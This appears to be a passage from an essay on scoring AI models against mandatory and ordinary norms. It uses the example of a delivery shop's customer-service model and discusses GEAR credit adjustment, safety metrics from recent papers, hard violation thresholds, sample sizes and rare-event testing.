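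Hao and colleagues use this score only to describe partial progress. To choose which attempts to use for training, they apply a separate rule: an attempt must meet every mandatory criterion and any additional quality threshold the task sets. That rule suits training examples, since one undetected mistake could teach the model a bad habit. If all four of the shop's requirements were mandatory, the rule would accept 82% of A's replies and 74% of B's. Both the score and the rule would rank A above B, because neither sets a minimum compliance rate for a single norm across many responses.

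Even a full pass is only as reliable as the criteria and the judge. In one of their payroll tasks, an agent passed all 29 criteria, but a separate check of its files found that it had used a 19.5% tax rate instead of the required 22%.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, deal with credit that a response hasn't really earned. Their method, GEAR, draws a graph of which criteria depend on which others. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and the criterion depends on criterion $j$, its adjusted score is

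$$\hat q_i = p_i\,\big[\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains if $j$ fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion only applies when $j$ holds. With several prerequisites, the factors in brackets multiply.

The earlier reply wrongly offers a refund for the lamp but gives a delivery date in the right format. The judge scores the format 1 and the choice of action 0.1. If the right action is a strong prerequisite, the format score falls to $0.1+0.9\times0.2$, or 0.28. A plain weighted sum would count the format score in full, and "hard gating", which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, would count it as zero.

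Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks when trained with GEAR, 66.4 with the plain sum and 64.0 with hard gating. The three methods ranked in the same order for a Llama model. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gating did worst because judges make mistakes, and one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes credit that the response deserved.

That result is a good reason to let a response keep its other credit when it violates a hard norm. Under the proposed scheme, a wrong verdict on privacy changes only the count of privacy violations. GEAR could improve the compensatory score for constraints that depend on each other, but it can't replace the hard bars, because it produces a single weighted sum in which other criteria can offset a violation.

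The closest existing design to the proposal is in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which evaluates 15 models on two benchmarks of AI agents. It has two measures of safety. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity, $S_{\text{harm}}$, considers only the tasks with violations. It gives each one a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation, and subtracts the average from 1, so a higher score means milder violations. The two combine into

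$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}}).$$

Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They say they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, but they don't set a threshold for each norm.

The combined safety score has a milder form of the problem it is meant to avoid. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its tasks and an agent with severe violations in 1% both score 0.99. Harm severity can also be misleading when read alone. If an agent's only violations are ten severe ones, its harm severity value is 0. If it also commits 30 minor violations in other tasks, the value rises to 0.56, although the agent has done more harm. A careful reader would notice that compliance also falls, but counting the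 violations of each norm avoids the problem.

Small samples are a further limitation. One of the two benchmarks, which simulates an airline's customer service, has only 26 tasks once those with known errors are removed, and each model attempts each task five times. An agent with no violations would have an upper limit of 2.3% if all 130 runs were independent, and 10.9% if the five runs of each task always gave the same result. Neither is low enough to meet a 1% threshold.

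### Objections

Many users want one number because they have to choose one model and don't have time to study a table. The scheme can rank the models that have cleared every hard bar by their compensatory scores and list the rest separately as "undecided" or "failed on privacy". A buyer then needs to read only one label and one number per model. One drawback is that a single extra violation can move a model from the top of the list to "undecided", but that label accurately describes what the shop knows, and more testing can settle the model's status.

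The proposal is for reporting results and deciding which models to use. Training is harder because reinforcement learning requires a number for every response, and a limit on a model's violation rate doesn't provide one. A developer could subtract a large penalty for each violation of a hard norm, but the results for hard gating suggest that the details would need testing.

Choosing tiers and weights involves value judgements, but so does strict scoring, which treats a leak and an overlong reply as equally bad. If the list of hard norms is published, people can at least disagree with it. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) recommends that anyone who uses weights give evidence for them and argue that a score on one measure can't undermine safety overall.

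An evaluator can also check how much the ranking depends on the weights. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of models' safety, security and privacy, reranked the models under six sets of priorities and 10,000 random sets of weights. The broad groups of better and worse models stayed the same, but the order within them changed. For the shop, no choice of weights would put B ahead on the compensatory score, because A is better on all three requirements. The decision depends entirely on whether the shop treats privacy as a hard norm, so the shop should debate that, preferably with whoever is responsible for data protection.

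The most serious practical difficulty is that rare norms take many conversations to test. Writing prompts to which the norm applies reduces the shop's 6,000 conversations to 299, but the resulting violation rate is for those prompts, and real conversations may be easier or harder. Kaur points out that finding no violations on test prompts puts no limit on the rate in real use unless something connects the two. In a comparison of two well-known safety benchmarks with real users' queries, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The shop could reduce this problem by basing its prompts on real courier logs.

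Better sampling can also help estimate how often rare failures occur. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift sampling towards the partly written responses that seem most likely to end in a failure, then correct for this when they estimate the failure's probability. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), researchers steer a model towards unsafe outputs and reweight the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. Both approaches use the model's internal activations, which a shop that rents a model usually can't see. They also estimate only how often a model fails on given prompts, not how often customers send such prompts.

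Skilled attackers can provide strong evidence from few trials. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts, an equal shift in the odds between a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05% would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response. The campaign's success rate against safe models matters as much as its rate against unsafe ones, because a campaign that succeeds against nearly every model provides little evidence about whether a particular model is safe.

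For some norms, even this won't be enough, because showing a violation rate below 0.001% takes almost 300,000 exposures without a violation. The evaluator should then say that testing can't establish the required rate, and the organisation has to rely on other safeguards. For example, the shop could remove other customers' names and addresses from the courier's log before the model reads it, which would protect those customers however the model behaves.

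Finally, published tiers could encourage developers to neglect everything outside the top one. This is partly intended, because a developer with limited time should fix leaks before word-count errors. But the lower tier can also contain important norms. A wrong delivery date might make a customer take a day off work for nothing, yet it counts no more in an average than a missing case number.

Minimum pass rates for the ordinary norms would limit this neglect. The shop could require at least 90% on the delivery date and 80% on the word limit, both of which model B meets. These minimums can be much looser than the hard bars, so checking them takes fewer exposures. Publishing every norm's pass rate also helps, because customers can see that a model with a respectable average omits the case number in one reply out of five. Developers may still do only what each minimum requires, so the shop can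 raise the minimums as models improve. It can also keep its test prompts private so that developers have to improve the behaviour itself.
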